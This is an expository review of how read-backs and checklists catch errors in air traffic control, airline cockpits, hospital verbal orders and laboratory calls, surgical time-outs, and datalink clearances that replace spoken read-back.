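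Controllers expect correct read-backs, and more than 99% of them are correct. An approach controller handling almost 200 messages an hour would hear fewer than two wrong read-backs in that time. Such rare errors are hard to notice, as are the faults that flight crews almost never find when running a checklist. The controller also has to plan the next transmission while listening. Cardosi calls it unrealistic to expect controllers to catch every error while doing the rest of their work.

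Correcting one mistake in a read-back can make a controller miss another. An en route controller told a pilot to keep to 200 knots and gave him an altimeter setting of 2997. The pilot read back 300 knots and 2977. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last, and missed the speed. In another case, controllers told a pilot to climb to 10,000 feet and heard him read back "13". They corrected a different number in the same read-back but not the altitude.

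Having more people listen helps only if they don't all expect to hear the same thing. One airline crew had been told to expect runway 18 right and had landed there recently. Everyone in the cockpit was wearing a headset, but they all missed it when the controller apparently cleared them for 18 left. In the approach study, a pilot read back a heading of 060 instead of 080, but someone on the same aircraft made the next call to check that it was 080. Cardosi and colleagues think another crew member had probably heard the heading correctly.

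Pilots sometimes make a controller's job harder by reading back a guess and waiting to see if the controller objects. This is risky because approach controllers missed 40% of errors. Asking takes one more exchange, and approach pilots asked 127 times, more often than they made errors.

Telling controllers to pay attention is unlikely to help much, since most of them already do. Cardosi and colleagues suggest including wrong read-backs in training exercises so that controllers get used to hearing them. Villamarín Salomón similarly proposes sending office workers harmless test emails. A facility that also planted errors in refresher training could measure how many each controller caught, though people who know they are in an exercise probably listen harder.

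### Could software do the listening?

Speech recognition software could check read-backs alongside the controller. It would transcribe the clearance and the read-back, match them by call sign, compare the numbers and warn the controller if they differed. It would keep checking even when a supervisor distracted the controller. However, software that uses context to guess unclear words could also show expectation bias, by transcribing a mumbled digit as the one in the clearance.

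The main difficulty is that wrong read-backs are so rare that most of the software's warnings would be false alarms. A heading and an altitude might contain six digits, which the software would have to recognize in both the clearance and the read-back. If it got one digit in 200 wrong, for example, about 6% of the correct pairs would seem not to match. In 1,000 read-backs, about nine would be wrong and almost 60 would set off a false alarm. Even if the software caught all nine, an approach controller would have caught five or six of them anyway, so he would get three or four useful warnings and almost 60 false alarms, or about a dozen false alarms an hour. The experiments on computer dialogs suggest that he would soon stop reading the warnings.

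Designers would also have to choose between the same rules as the researchers. Software that applied the 2009 definition would flag seven out of ten answers. A looser rule that compared only the numbers would flag nothing most of the time, but it would not have flagged "leaving 310 for 270" either.

A useful system would therefore need to recognize digits very accurately or warn only about the most dangerous items, such as runways and altitudes. It should be judged by how many errors it catches that the controller missed and how many false alarms it gives for each of those errors, since the detection rate alone is a poor measure of either.

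### Correct read-backs of the wrong clearance

Sometimes a controller says something other than what he meant, and the pilot repeats it correctly. If the controller then fails to notice his own mistake in the read-back, Cardosi and colleagues call it a "hearback Type II" error. They also include a few cases in which a pilot announced a plan that the controller should have recognised as a problem. The incident reports contained 73 such errors, 18% of the total. In 32% of them, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow.

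One controller meant to assign a heading of 050 but said 200. Another ordered a right turn instead of a left. A third cleared an aircraft down to 24,000 feet, believing he had said 28,000. Each could have caught his mistake in the read-back, but he was listening for what he thought he had said.

The Volpe Center study of ground control looked at some controllers' mistakes, such as sending a pilot to the wrong runway. But counts of read-back errors leave out wrong clearances, because an accurate read-back matches the clearance even when the clearance is wrong. The error rate of under 1% therefore covers only pilots' mistakes in repeating clearances, and nobody can tell from it how often controllers issue wrong ones. Software that compared the two transcripts would miss wrong clearances for the same reason, and would need other information to catch them, such as the position of nearby aircraft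 or the runway in use.

The usual advice to controllers is to check the read-back against their written notes. This catches the mistake if the controller wrote down the right altitude and then misspoke, but not if the note is wrong too. One controller gave an aircraft a clearance to 14,000 feet that he had meant for another, and also entered the wrong altitude in that aircraft's data on his screen. The pilot's read-back matched both the clearance and the entry, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake.

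Pilots can also read back a clearance correctly and then carry it out wrongly. A pilot on the approach tapes repeated a radio frequency accurately but dialled in a different one, and had to call back and ask for it again.

A read-back is therefore good at catching differences between what the controller said and what the pilot repeated, but only if the controller is listening. To catch a wrong clearance, somebody has to compare it with the situation. On the approach tapes, a controller gave a speed restriction to flight 51 when he meant flight 1751 of the same airline. Instead of reading it back, the pilot asked whether the message was for flight 51, and the controller realised his mistake.

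## Observers in the cockpit: how checklists are carried out on ordinary flights

To see whether pilots check before they answer, researchers have sat in the cockpit's spare seat, or jump seat, and watched crews run their checklists on ordinary airline flights. A recording of a pilot answering "set" does not show whether the pilot looked at the flaps first.

For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, rode on 60 flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008. He recorded every departure from the airline's written procedures that he could see, however minor, and counted 899, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 194 were in using checklists, 391 in monitoring the aircraft or the other pilot's actions, and 314 in operating the aircraft, such as setting a switch or entering a route. Dismukes and Berman call these departures deviations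 because some were reasonable choices, such as listening to a controller instead of making a routine call on time.

### What one observer can see

Berman observed alone, with no one else's notes to compare with his, and at busy moments he was too occupied with writing to see everything. He judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads, so he would have counted a pilot who faced the correct panel without reading it as having checked it, and he might have missed a sideways glance at a gauge. He often couldn't tell whether a deviation was deliberate. The crews also knew he was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

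Some crews followed procedures much more closely than others. Berman saw two or fewer checklist deviations on each of 31 flights, and between three and 13 on each of the other 29. Crews with many checklist deviations before take-off also tended to have many afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), which suggests that crews differed in their habits. But Berman recorded more checklist deviations on the aircraft and procedures he knew best, so some of the variation may come from what he was able to notice.

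### Six kinds of checklist deviation

The table shows how often Berman saw each kind of checklist deviation and how often anybody caught it.

| Deviation | Times seen | Times caught |
|---|---|---|
| Using a verification list as a do list | 48 | 1 |
| Answering without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Leaving out an item, or doing it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| Starting a checklist at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
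| Running a checklist from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Not starting a checklist | 13 | 10 |

Pilots usually noticed when a colleague forgot to call for a whole checklist, but they rarely objected to one done badly.

The most common deviation was using a verification list as a do list. Pilots at these airlines are supposed to set the controls from memory, in a sequence called a flow, and then use the list to check their work. In 48 cases they skipped some or all of the flow and set the controls while reading the list, so any step in the flow that wasn't on the list might not get done.

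For example, one airline had a flow for the descent that included turning on the seat-belt sign, checking the cabin pressurisation and scanning the flight instruments for failure warnings. The checklist repeated only the first two items, so a pilot who skipped the flow and went straight to the checklist would miss the instrument scan.

Crews used this list as a do list most of the time, so Dismukes and Berman suspect that the procedure did not suit real flights. In *Designing a Better Error Trap* (2010), Berman and Dismukes note that many people find it hard to make themselves check something carefully twice within a short time. Students in Masuda and colleagues' experiment likewise hurried through their second search when they could see what they had already clicked.

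### Answering without looking

In 43 cases, a pilot answered without looking at the item, answered before looking, or gave the correct answer for an item that was wrongly set. On one flight the first officer read out "Doors?" and the captain said "Closed" while looking down at his flight bag. The first officer noticed that the aft cargo door was open. On another flight the item was the "APU bleed", a supply of air from the aircraft's auxiliary engine. The captain looked at the switch and answered "On", but it was off.

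A reminder to look might have helped the captain with the flight bag, but it would not have helped the captain who looked at the switch and apparently saw what he expected to see.

Pilots who don't look may be relying on remembering that they set the item a minute earlier. Dismukes and Berman point out that written procedures are often vague about whether this is acceptable. Pilots have to rely on memory for some items, such as whether the ground crew has signalled that its equipment is clear. But a pilot who sets the same switch several times a day may be remembering an earlier flight.

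Degani and Wiener had seen the same behaviour almost twenty years before, when they observed 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline. Pilots often gave the correct response as soon as they heard the item, especially when they were busy on the approach to landing. Several had developed their own safeguard of looking over the panel after answering the whole list, to see whether their answers had been true. Degani and Wiener thought these pilots sensed that the official check had been poor. But the extra look requires spare time, and an interruption can easily prevent it.

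Degani and Wiener also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. Almost all agreed that checklists often became an automatic routine, in which they answered from memory. Many said they had at some time looked at an item that was in the wrong position and seen it as correct.

### Why crews recite the list or rush it

Some crews had the checklist card at hand but did not read it. At night, some pilots took it out but did not turn on a light to read it by. Others touched the card, left it in its slot and recited the list. One flight engineer ran every checklist of a trip from memory with his card wedged in a crack at the edge of his panel. Some pilots had kept reaching for the card after they stopped reading it, much as Kajita's participants kept pointing and calling under time pressure after they had begun to skip looking.

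These observations show what pilots do but not how often they do it. Degani and Wiener explain in *Cockpit Checklists*, the 1993 journal version of their study, that they took no notes during the flights and did not intend to produce statistics. They had not told the crews exactly what they were studying, so these pilots had less reason than Berman's to do their checklists more carefully than usual.

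One reason pilots recite checklists is that they repeat them so often. Pilots on short routes may run the same checklists three to ten times a day, and one airline's lists for the DC-9-50 contained 81 items between engine start and take-off. Pilots saved time by reading out several items at once and then answering them together, or by flicking switches as they read.

Shortening the list may not solve the problem, because a short list is easy to memorise. Degani and Wiener observed an airline whose Boeing 757 checklist was very short. Two of the six 757 crews they watched skipped all the in-flight checklists on one leg of their trip. Both legs were short and came at the end of the day. On each, the first officer was flying, the captain ignored the checklists, and the first officer said nothing.

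Like workers who point and call, pilots rarely find anything wrong when they check. Degani and Wiener compare them to drivers who know what a seat belt is for but have never needed one. Airlines also press crews to leave on time, and people who scan a panel faster make more mistakes.

Berman did not find significantly more deviations on the 15 flights that were running late. This is only weak evidence that time pressure has no effect, since a crew may also rush to keep a punctual flight on time.

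### Who speaks up

Someone caught or at least mentioned only 161 of the 899 deviations (18%), and only 14% of the checklist deviations. The two pilots caught 129 (14%) without help. Air traffic controllers caught 17, and Berman caught 11 from the jump seat. The person in that seat is technically part of the crew, so he had to speak up about significant hazards.

Other researchers have found that crews catch a higher share of errors. Dismukes and Berman cite a 1999 study of airline safety audits, in which crews caught 36%, and a 2006 simulator study, in which they caught 63%. Berman's figure is probably lower partly because he counted trivial deviations, which a colleague might sensibly let pass.

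How often the monitoring pilot caught deviations differed greatly by rank. Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations made by first officers who were flying, while first officers caught only 12.1% of those made by captains who were flying. Berman, observing from the jump seat, could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet more often.

Earlier simulator studies suggest that pilots keeping quiet is at least part of the reason. First officers tended to hint at a problem where captains gave orders, and they were less likely to challenge a mistake if doing so would embarrass the captain. Captains and first officers who had not spoken up most often said they had noticed the error but thought it too minor to mention. A checklist that relies on two people checking each other is therefore weaker when one of them outranks the other.

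Pilots almost never pointed out that a colleague had skipped a check. In 113 cases a pilot skipped a required check, such as confirming an altitude the other pilot had just entered, and only one of these omissions was caught. If the altitude is correct, nothing draws attention to the missing check.

Crews also have to say "one thousand to go" shortly before they reach an assigned altitude. Berman recorded 137 cases in which they omitted this call or made it late, often after an automatic chime had sounded. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed the call about a third of the time. A pilot who waits for the chime adds no independent check, and the chime may not sound if the crew has set up the automation wrongly.

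### How much the deviations mattered

Dismukes and Berman stress that crews did the vast majority of their work correctly. At one airline, the ten checklists for a flight contained 197 challenges and responses, and the two researchers estimate that crews made errors in well under 1% of the opportunities for error.

That estimate depends on how one counts opportunities for error. Dividing the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight by 197 gives 1.6%. The rate falls below 1% only if one counts several opportunities per item, on the grounds that a pilot can use the wrong words, fail to look or fail to answer. Either way, pilots handled nearly all the items properly, as far as Berman could see.

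Of 518 deviations on a sample of 31 flights, 460 (89%) had no discernible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. Another 12 led to further errors, and 44 put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as flying at the wrong speed or with a system set incorrectly. Only five of those 44 were checklist deviations.

The 89% figure is reassuring about the aviation system as a whole, which has many overlapping protections. It is much weaker evidence about whether the checks are needed, because skipping a check can do harm only when there is a fault the check would have caught.

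Berman saw crews catch some mistakes with checklists and miss others. One captain forgot to tune a navigation radio for landing, and the crew found the mistake when they reached that item on the approach checklist. On another flight, a first officer forgot to put the pressurisation system into flight mode, a step that only a few of the airline's Boeing 737s required. The crew then ran two checklists that covered the pressurisation panel and missed the mistake both times. A wrong pressurisation setting has contributed to a fatal crash.

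### Pointing at the switches

Degani and Wiener recommended in 1990 that pilots touch the controls and displays as they run a checklist, and in 1993 they added pointing as an alternative. They reasoned that the hand guides the eye to a particular gauge and keeps it there. This is close to pointing-and-calling, except that a second pilot can also see where the first is pointing.

Berman watched one first officer point to each item on the overhead panel while calling it out. Berman and Dismukes recommend the technique because it draws both pilots' attention to the item and slows the checklist slightly. They also favour a procedure called "point and shoot", in which one pilot points to a newly entered altitude and the other confirms it aloud. At some airlines the second pilot points as well.

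Neither team tested whether pointing reduces errors in the cockpit. The laboratory experiments suggest that pointing would make pilots look more consistently, which might have helped the captain who was looking at his flight bag. It might have done less for the captain who misread the switch, since most of the students who pointed at a shape in Haga's experiment still failed to notice the gap in it.

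### Better lists, training and sensors

Both teams also suggest changing the wording. On one checklist, the answer to "Hydraulics" was "Set and checked", which covered both the pump switches overhead and the pressure gauges in front of the pilots. Some pilots looked only at the switches. Dismukes and Berman suggest naming both in the answer, as in "Gauges checked and switches on", or splitting such items in two, although a longer list gives crews more items to miss.

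Degani and Wiener advise putting the most critical items first, before anyone is likely to interrupt, and repeating the few items whose settings may change while the aircraft taxis, such as the flaps. They admit that this repetition conflicts with keeping lists short. Many airlines revised their checklists using this advice, and Dismukes and Berman had the impression that checklist design had improved considerably. But they did not compare crews' error rates before and after the changes.

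For training, Dismukes and Berman propose that an instructor secretly ask one pilot to make a mistake for the other to catch. They also suggest using eye-trackers to show pilots how long they looked at each item, since a look of less than 0.3 seconds is too short to take in the information. Eye-tracking would avoid the main weakness of watching from the jump seat. Barshi, who describes NASA's eye-tracking studies, does not say how often pilots failed to look. Dismukes and Berman call for experiments to test their proposals.

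Electronic checklists can keep track of unfinished items, and some can sense whether a control is in the right position. Boorman (2001) evaluates them against two decades of airline accidents in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* and argues that they reduce or eliminate several kinds of error found with paper lists. Boorman worked for Boeing, which makes aircraft with such checklists. Only one of Berman's 60 flights had an electronic checklist, so he could not compare the two types.

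Even a checklist with sensors depends on the crew opening the right page. Barshi describes Boeing 777s that rolled onto the runway with their flaps retracted, sometimes with the "After Start" checklist still on the screen because something had interrupted the crew. On the later 787, the "Before Takeoff" checklist appears automatically when the aircraft nears the end of the runway selected for departure, but Barshi warns that the flaps may still be set for a different take-off.

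## Hospital audits and trials of read-back

US hospitals borrowed read-back from aviation to prevent mistakes in spoken orders and test results. Hospital studies show that repeating a message back catches errors and takes only a few seconds. There is less evidence that it improves patient outcomes, and hospitals find it hard to tell whether their staff are doing it.

### How the US rule came and went

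A verbal order is an instruction a doctor gives aloud, in person or by telephone, instead of writing or typing it. A critical test result is abnormal enough that the patient may need immediate treatment, so laboratories often report it by telephone.

In the early 2000s, the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits US hospitals, made read-back one of its National Patient Safety Goals. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the receiver of an order should write it down in full or enter it into a computer, read it back, and get confirmation from the person who gave it. The same applied to test results. *Read Back Results Policy* (Gelineau, 2004), a page from one laboratory's procedure manual, dates the rule for telephoned results to 2004.

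If a nurse writes down a spoken order and then reads it back from her note, the check also covers the record that other staff will act on. If a doctor orders 15 milligrams of a drug and the nurse correctly repeats "fifteen" but then writes 50, the doctor has no chance to notice. If she writes 50 first and reads from her note, she will say "fifty" and the doctor can correct her.

Requiring a spoken confirmation at the end is stricter than ICAO's rule, which lets a controller stay silent after a correct read-back. AHRQ, the federal agency that publishes the teach-back guide, calls the whole exchange, including the sender's confirmation, a check-back.

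The Pennsylvania advisory describes one mistake that read-back could easily miss. After the pharmacy had closed, staff took the antibiotic Zosyn from the night cabinet and gave a patient two doses. The next day the pharmacy told the nurses that Zosyn is derived from penicillin, and they stopped it, presumably because the patient was allergic. The patient was not harmed. A nurse could have read back "Zosyn" correctly, and the doctor could have confirmed it, without either of them thinking of the allergy.

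The Joint Commission's hospital standards used to require staff to record a verbal order or critical result and read it back before acting on it. The Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) show that it deleted this requirement effective January 1, 2026. *Accreditation 360* (2025), a Joint Commission training webinar, lists the three remaining requirements on verbal orders: hospitals must keep verbal medication orders to a minimum, let only authorised staff accept and record verbal orders, and have the responsible practitioner date, time and authenticate every order.

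Under the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide* for 2026, surveyors, the inspectors who visit hospitals, check that a hospital has a policy for minimising verbal orders and still ask whether it requires read-back for every one. The goal on critical results in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) requires hospitals to define in writing which results are critical, who reports them to whom and how quickly. Neither that goal nor the surveyors' guidance on it mentions read-back.

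A hospital that stopped requiring read-back for verbal orders would probably have to explain why to a surveyor, while one that stopped requiring it for telephoned results might not. Hospitals heard in the webinar that the expectations for compliance had not changed.

The deletion was part of a larger cut, from 1,551 requirements to 774. In *Joint Commission cuts standards by 50% in sweeping overhaul* (Becker's Hospital Review), the Joint Commission's chief executive, Jonathan Perlin, describes dropping requirements whose benefit did not justify the effort. The reviewers also looked for requirements that were redundant, obsolete or poorly supported by evidence. Perlin did not single out read-back, so the deletion does not show that the Joint Commission thinks it ineffective.

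### Errors on the laboratory telephone

*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) reports how many errors read-back caught at three healthcare organisations. Laboratory staff asked whoever took a critical result by telephone to repeat it. In 822 calls, they detected and corrected 29 errors (3.5%). Calls to physicians had the highest error rate, so a listener's seniority is no reason to skip read-back.

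Asking for the repetition and hearing it took an average of 12.8 seconds, or just under three hours for all 822 calls. That is about six minutes for each error caught, which is little time to spend if it prevents a wrong treatment, but Barenfanger and colleagues counted only errors and did not measure harm to patients. Some of the 29 errors might have made no difference, and staff might have discovered others when they looked up the result on a computer.

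The count also leaves out any errors that the laboratory staff failed to notice. If they had corrected only 60% of errors, as the approach controllers on the FAA tapes did, there would have been about 48 errors, 19 of them uncorrected. The laboratory staff probably did better, since they dealt with one call at a time and likely had the result in front of them.

The error rate was higher at Tygerberg Hospital in South Africa, where researchers monitored every critical chemistry result that pathologists telephoned in one month. Recipients had to repeat the patient's name, folder number and results. In 472 calls, the callers detected 51 errors (10.8%). About 33 of these were in the folder number and only three in the name.

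A folder number means nothing to the person writing it down, so a wrong digit doesn't stand out. The mistake could attach a result to another patient, although staff might notice if the name was correct. The remaining 15 or so errors, presumably in the results themselves, occurred in about 3% of calls, which is close to the American figure. The two rates may therefore differ mainly because the South African callers also asked for a long number.

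Both rates are well above the under 1% for pilots on the FAA tapes. Pilots read back all day in standard phrases, whereas a nurse on a ward may take a critical result only occasionally, from a laboratory worker she has never met. The comparison is rough because each research team defined errors differently.

### Remembering a message in an emergency

Repeating a message might also help the receiver remember it. To test this, researchers simulated 88 medical crises. They gave facts about the patient to anaesthetic assistants and to nurses from recovery units, where patients wake up after surgery. The crisis then prompted a call to an anaesthetist who knew nothing about the case. The researchers used video recordings to note each time somebody told the anaesthetist one of the facts, and whether the anaesthetist repeated it, answered another way or said nothing.

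Anaesthetists were 8.27 times as likely to know a fact they had repeated as one they had not answered, and 3.16 times as likely to know one they had answered in some other way. These figures are probably odds ratios. If they were ratios of probabilities, the anaesthetists could have known at most 12% of the facts they had not answered, since 8.27 times any higher share would be more than 100%.

If they knew half of those facts, the odds ratios would mean that they knew about 76% of the facts they had answered in some other way and 89% of those they had repeated. On these assumptions, most of the difference comes from answering at all, and repeating the words adds less.

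Even that smaller amount may not be an effect of repeating, because the anaesthetists chose what to repeat. They could only repeat facts they had heard, and they probably chose the ones that seemed important, which they would have remembered better anyway. In a stronger experiment, researchers would pick some anaesthetists at random and tell them to repeat everything.

The result seems to conflict with Healy and Schneider's finding that repeating navigation commands made students less accurate, but that happened only with longer messages. A colleague in a crisis may mention facts one at a time, and knowing that a patient has asthma, for example, is easier than carrying out a sequence of commands in the right order.

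### Orders in the trauma room

The leader of a trauma team gives orders to several busy people at once, and an order that nobody answers may be one that nobody has taken on. El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues (2017) studied such orders at a children's trauma centre that filmed its trauma cases between January and September 2016. Two reviewers independently went through 89 videos and found 387 verbal orders from team leaders. Of these orders, 96% were audible, but leaders directed only 33% at a particular person, and teams used closed-loop communication for only 26%.

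Teams completed closed-loop orders sooner than other orders. *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation* reports a hazard ratio of 3.6 (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 5.3), which means that at any given moment, teams were completing outstanding closed-loop orders at 3.6 times the rate of other outstanding orders. The average order took 3.85 minutes. Neither advance warning from the ambulance service nor the level of alert at which the hospital had called the team made a significant difference to the time.

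The association is strong, but nobody chose at random which orders to repeat, so it could have several other explanations. A nurse standing beside the oxygen supply with her hands free can answer an order for oxygen at once and carry it out within seconds. If she is struggling to put a needle in a small child's vein, she may neither answer the next order nor start on it for several minutes. Her workload would then explain both the missing reply and the delay.

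How the leader gives the order could also matter more than the reply. "Anna, give the fluids" is easier to answer than "Can we get some fluids?", and more likely to be carried out, because nobody can assume that a colleague is doing it. If this explains the result, leaders could gain much of the benefit just by using names. Differences in skill between teams may also contribute. The 387 orders came from 89 cases, more than four per case on average, and a well-drilled team might both close its loops and work quickly.

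Closing the loop could still plausibly save some time, because a leader who hears no reply can repeat the order immediately instead of discovering two minutes later that nobody has started. Researchers could measure any time saved by running simulated emergencies with identical orders and training a random half of the teams to repeat them back.

The StatPearls review of closed-loop communication found little empirical evidence that it is useful in healthcare. The review cites Hargestam and colleagues, who found that people with experience of two or more simulated trauma courses closed the loop more often than those with none. Training may therefore change how teams talk, but this finding does not show whether patients benefit.

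### How often staff read back

Hospitals differed in how far and how fast they adopted the rule. Cincinnati Children's Hospital extended read-back from telephone calls to the bedside, according to the Today's Hospitalist article *To prevent ordering errors one hospital is bringing read backs*. UR Medicine Labs, a university laboratory, told its clients in *Verbal Results Read-back Verification* (2014) that it would be "fully implementing" the practice from March 2014, ten years after the date in Gelineau's policy.

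Harris, Leech and colleagues, in *Improving Critical Value Read-Back Failure Rate by Modifying the Notification Procedure*, measured how often the appropriate doctor failed to read back a critical result within five minutes. The failure rate was 49.5% of 301 cases when the hospital called the doctor who had admitted the patient. It fell to 31.3% of 201 cases after the hospital switched to calling whoever had most recently written in the patient's record. The failure rate at 30 minutes did not change significantly.

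Most of these failures were probably failures to reach the right doctor. The hospital changed only whom it called first, and failures were more common when staff had to make more calls. Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement* describes a similar problem at another hospital, where chart audits found that staff did not always follow the procedure. The explanation was that they were not calling the doctors with critical results. A high "read-back failure" rate may therefore have little to do with people's willingness to repeat what they hear.

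A more basic weakness of chart audits is that they can find a missing note but can't show whether a recorded read-back took place. A nurse who writes "read back" out of habit after every telephone order will have a perfect record even if she never reads an order back.

The hospital in the Relias article also had people watch staff on the wards and correct them on the spot. This is better evidence, though staff may be more careful while somebody is watching, as the construction workers in Osaka seem to have been.

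A hospital could check more accurately whether staff read results back by recording its laboratory's telephone line, as air traffic control does, and comparing a sample of calls with the notes in patients' charts. It could then judge how far to trust the rest of its records from the share of notes with no matching read-back on the recording.

### Ticking off the surgical time-out

The surgical safety checklist has the same problem with records. During the time-out, the team stops immediately before the first incision and agrees on the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. The Joint Commission requires the surgeon, the anaesthesia staff, the circulating nurse and the operating room technician to take part. The hospital must document that the time-out took place but may decide how much to write down.

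A tick can therefore stand for a careful exchange or for a nurse reading three lines aloud while the surgeon adjusts a lamp. Hospitals that measure compliance by counting ticks will probably overestimate it. Teams have a reason to tick items they skipped, because someone may ask about an empty box, but they will leave a completed item blank only by oversight.

The Joint Commission requires hospitals to have a list for an earlier step, when staff verify that the consent form, scans, blood and implants are available. Hospitals must use the list consistently but need not document its use for each patient. This removes the temptation to tick a box falsely, but it also leaves auditors with no record to examine.

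The Joint Commission tells surveyors to watch operations as well as check paperwork, and to ask who leads the time-out and what happens when a team does not follow the process. For the earlier check, they also ask whether staff feel safe to speak up. A nurse may find it as hard to interrupt a surgeon as a first officer does to correct a captain. The inspections are unannounced, but the team knows when surveyors are in the operating room.

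A time-out can catch some mistakes that a telephone read-back can't. If a doctor says "left knee" on the telephone when he means the right, the nurse can only repeat what he said. During a time-out, the operating room team can compare the words with the consent form, the scans and the mark the surgeon made on the patient's skin, with the patient's help if possible. This works only if somebody looks at them. If the nurse reads "left knee" from the schedule and everyone else just agrees, nobody has checked whether the schedule is right.

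## What happened when text messages and a button replaced spoken read-back

On many routes, pilots now answer a clearance by pressing a button instead of repeating it. Controllers send the clearance as text through controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), the main datalink system, and the crew usually answers "WILCO", short for "will comply". A WILCO looks the same whether or not anybody has understood the message, as does a click that approves an AI agent's action. Airline crews have used CPDLC over the oceans for more than 20 years, and their experience is the nearest thing to a large-scale test of removing the read-back.

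The change from spoken read-back to text messages and a button is not a clean test of read-back. Over the ocean, long-range voice messages go through a radio operator rather than a controller, so pilots there were often reading back to an intermediary.

### From the controller's screen to the flight computer

To route an airliner across the Atlantic differently from its flight plan, a controller selects a standard message and adds the new waypoints, the positions that define the route. The message appears on a cockpit display, sometimes over several pages. The pilots read it, silently or aloud depending on the airline, and choose an answer. The FAA's *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications*, part of the rules for controllers, lists WILCO, UNABLE and STANDBY among the valid answers. If the controller is unsure whether a clearance arrived, she must keep protecting the airspace it covers until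 the crew answers.

The crew also has to get the new route into the flight computer. Pressing LOAD copies the route from the message for the pilots to review, and pressing EXECUTE makes it active. ICAO's *OESB* (2025), a bulletin on common errors over the North Atlantic, gives the order as load, check, WILCO, execute. Another passage seems to put WILCO last, and *Gander's Bringing Back CPDLC Oceanic Reroutes* (Shieff, 2026) tells pilots not to send WILCO until they have loaded and executed the route.

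Both put loading the new route before sending WILCO ("will comply"). Some displays show the new waypoints only after a pilot presses LOAD, so a crew that sends WILCO first may be agreeing to fly a route it has not seen.

### What text removes and what it loses

A pilot can reread a text message as often as necessary, so she doesn't have to catch every number by ear or memorize it. Cardosi and Lennertz (2017), in *Flight Deck Human Factors Issues for National Airspace System (NAS) En Route*, add that text reduces congestion on the voice frequency and prevents a pilot from accepting a clearance meant for another aircraft. Preventing such mix-ups matters because similar call signs were a common cause of spoken errors.

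Text-message clearances depend on the network that carries them. FlightGlobal reports that a fault on the Iridium satellite network delayed some clearances by hours, so they no longer applied when they reached the aircraft. The international pilots' federation said it could not rule out a message reaching the wrong aircraft.

The controller loses the chance to hear a misunderstanding. A pilot who overlooks the time in "at 12:05, climb to 39,000 feet" might leave it out of a spoken read-back, and the controller could notice. With text, she gets the same WILCO whether or not the pilot saw the time. Other crews can't overhear the clearance and question it. Lennertz, Cardosi and Yost (2019) point out in *The Effects of Conditional Clearances on Altitude Deviations* that she also can't stress the time with her voice.

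### Slower answers and overlooked items

Simulator comparisons of text and voice provide more evidence about speed than about errors. Cardosi and Lennertz (2022), in *Flightcrew Human Factors in Message Complexity and Clearance Negotiation*, review three 2011 studies of pilots and controllers negotiating changes such as reroutes around bad weather. Text took longer than direct voice, and participants preferred voice, though they were also more used to it. In a 2008 simulation by Mueller and Lozito, crews answered nearly all text clearances within two minutes, and fewer than 5% switched to voice to negotiate. These results don't show whether pilots are more likely to fly a clearance incorrectly after reading it than after hearing it.

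Long clearances cause errors when written as well as when spoken. In a 1992 experiment by McGann, Lozito and Corker, pilots read clearances of two to five items, then either recalled them or judged whether an item had changed since the previous clearance. Accuracy fell with each added item up to four and stayed at that level with five.

In 2001, Smith and colleagues published a survey of 318 Boeing 747-400 pilots who had used text messages on South Pacific routes. Of those who had received clearances with several parts, 20% had overlooked a part at least once. Of those who had received conditional clearances, which allow an action only from or by a certain time or place, 21% had misunderstood one. These are percentages of pilots, not messages, so they can't be compared with the error rates for spoken read-backs.

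Pilots still asked questions when they had a button to press. In the same survey, 62% had switched to voice to resolve a question about a clearance, and 36% had rejected a clearance because its purpose was unclear. Cases where the crew has no doubts are more dangerous.

### Climbing half an hour early

In an ICAO example, a crew at 37,000 feet received a conditional clearance at about 11:33. The message told the pilots to maintain that level, start climbing to 39,000 feet at 12:05, reach it by 12:15 and report. They answered WILCO ("will comply"), but the aircraft was climbing by about 11:34, about half an hour early.

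Lennertz and colleagues conclude that crews who climb too early most likely overlook the line with the starting time and see only the more familiar one with the deadline. In 2017, the three US oceanic control centres sent "climb to reach [level] by [time]" about 43 times as often as "at [time] climb to [level]". Pilots who receive the common message alone can start climbing immediately, and they get used to doing so. Controllers can put "maintain [level]" at the top as a further cue to wait, but the crew in ICAO's example climbed early even with that line.

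Such cases are hard to turn into an error rate. In 2017, reviewers attributed 46 large height deviations (at least 300 feet from the cleared level) in the North Atlantic to pilots. Of these, 26 followed text clearances, 10 followed voice clearances, and 10 followed clearances whose medium was unknown. These counts don't show whether text was riskier, because the share of all clearances given by voice is unknown. Kraft (2014) provides more direct evidence on conditional clearances, finding that crews were more likely to climb early when the clearance came by text than by voice.

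Pilots reading a clearance also tend to see the altitude they asked for. Cardosi and Lennertz searched more than 4,000 FAA occurrence reports and found several examples. One crew requested 39,000 feet, received a clearance to 38,000 and climbed to 39,000. A spoken read-back doesn't always prevent this. Another crew requested 33,000 feet, received 30,000 by voice and read back 30,000 correctly, then reported level at 33,000.

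### New routes that crews misread or failed to load

Some standard messages are easy to misread. The examples below come from Cardosi and Lennertz and from the FAA's *North Atlantic (NAT)*, a notice to aircraft operators issued in January 2026.

| Message | What it means | How crews have misread it |
|---|---|---|
| "Cleared to [point] via route clearance" | Load a new route to this point | Fly straight to this point |
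| "Cleared route clearance" | Load a new route | Fly the route in the flight plan |
| "When can you accept [level]" | The controller is asking a question | Climb now |
| "Expect normal speed at [level]" | Information about a later speed | Climb to this level now |

EUROCONTROL's *Recommended Practices for CPDLC in Europe* (2026) also warns against treating the first message as a direct clearance. According to AIN (2026), it emphasises using the load function to avoid errors. Pilots who type coordinates by hand instead can make a mistake in each one.

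Loading a route from a text message creates its own chances for error. US controllers also send departure clearances by text, and a crew can often load a revised route by pressing a button. But this doesn't load the standard departure, the published path from the runway to the route. The pilots have to enter it again by hand, even if it hasn't changed.

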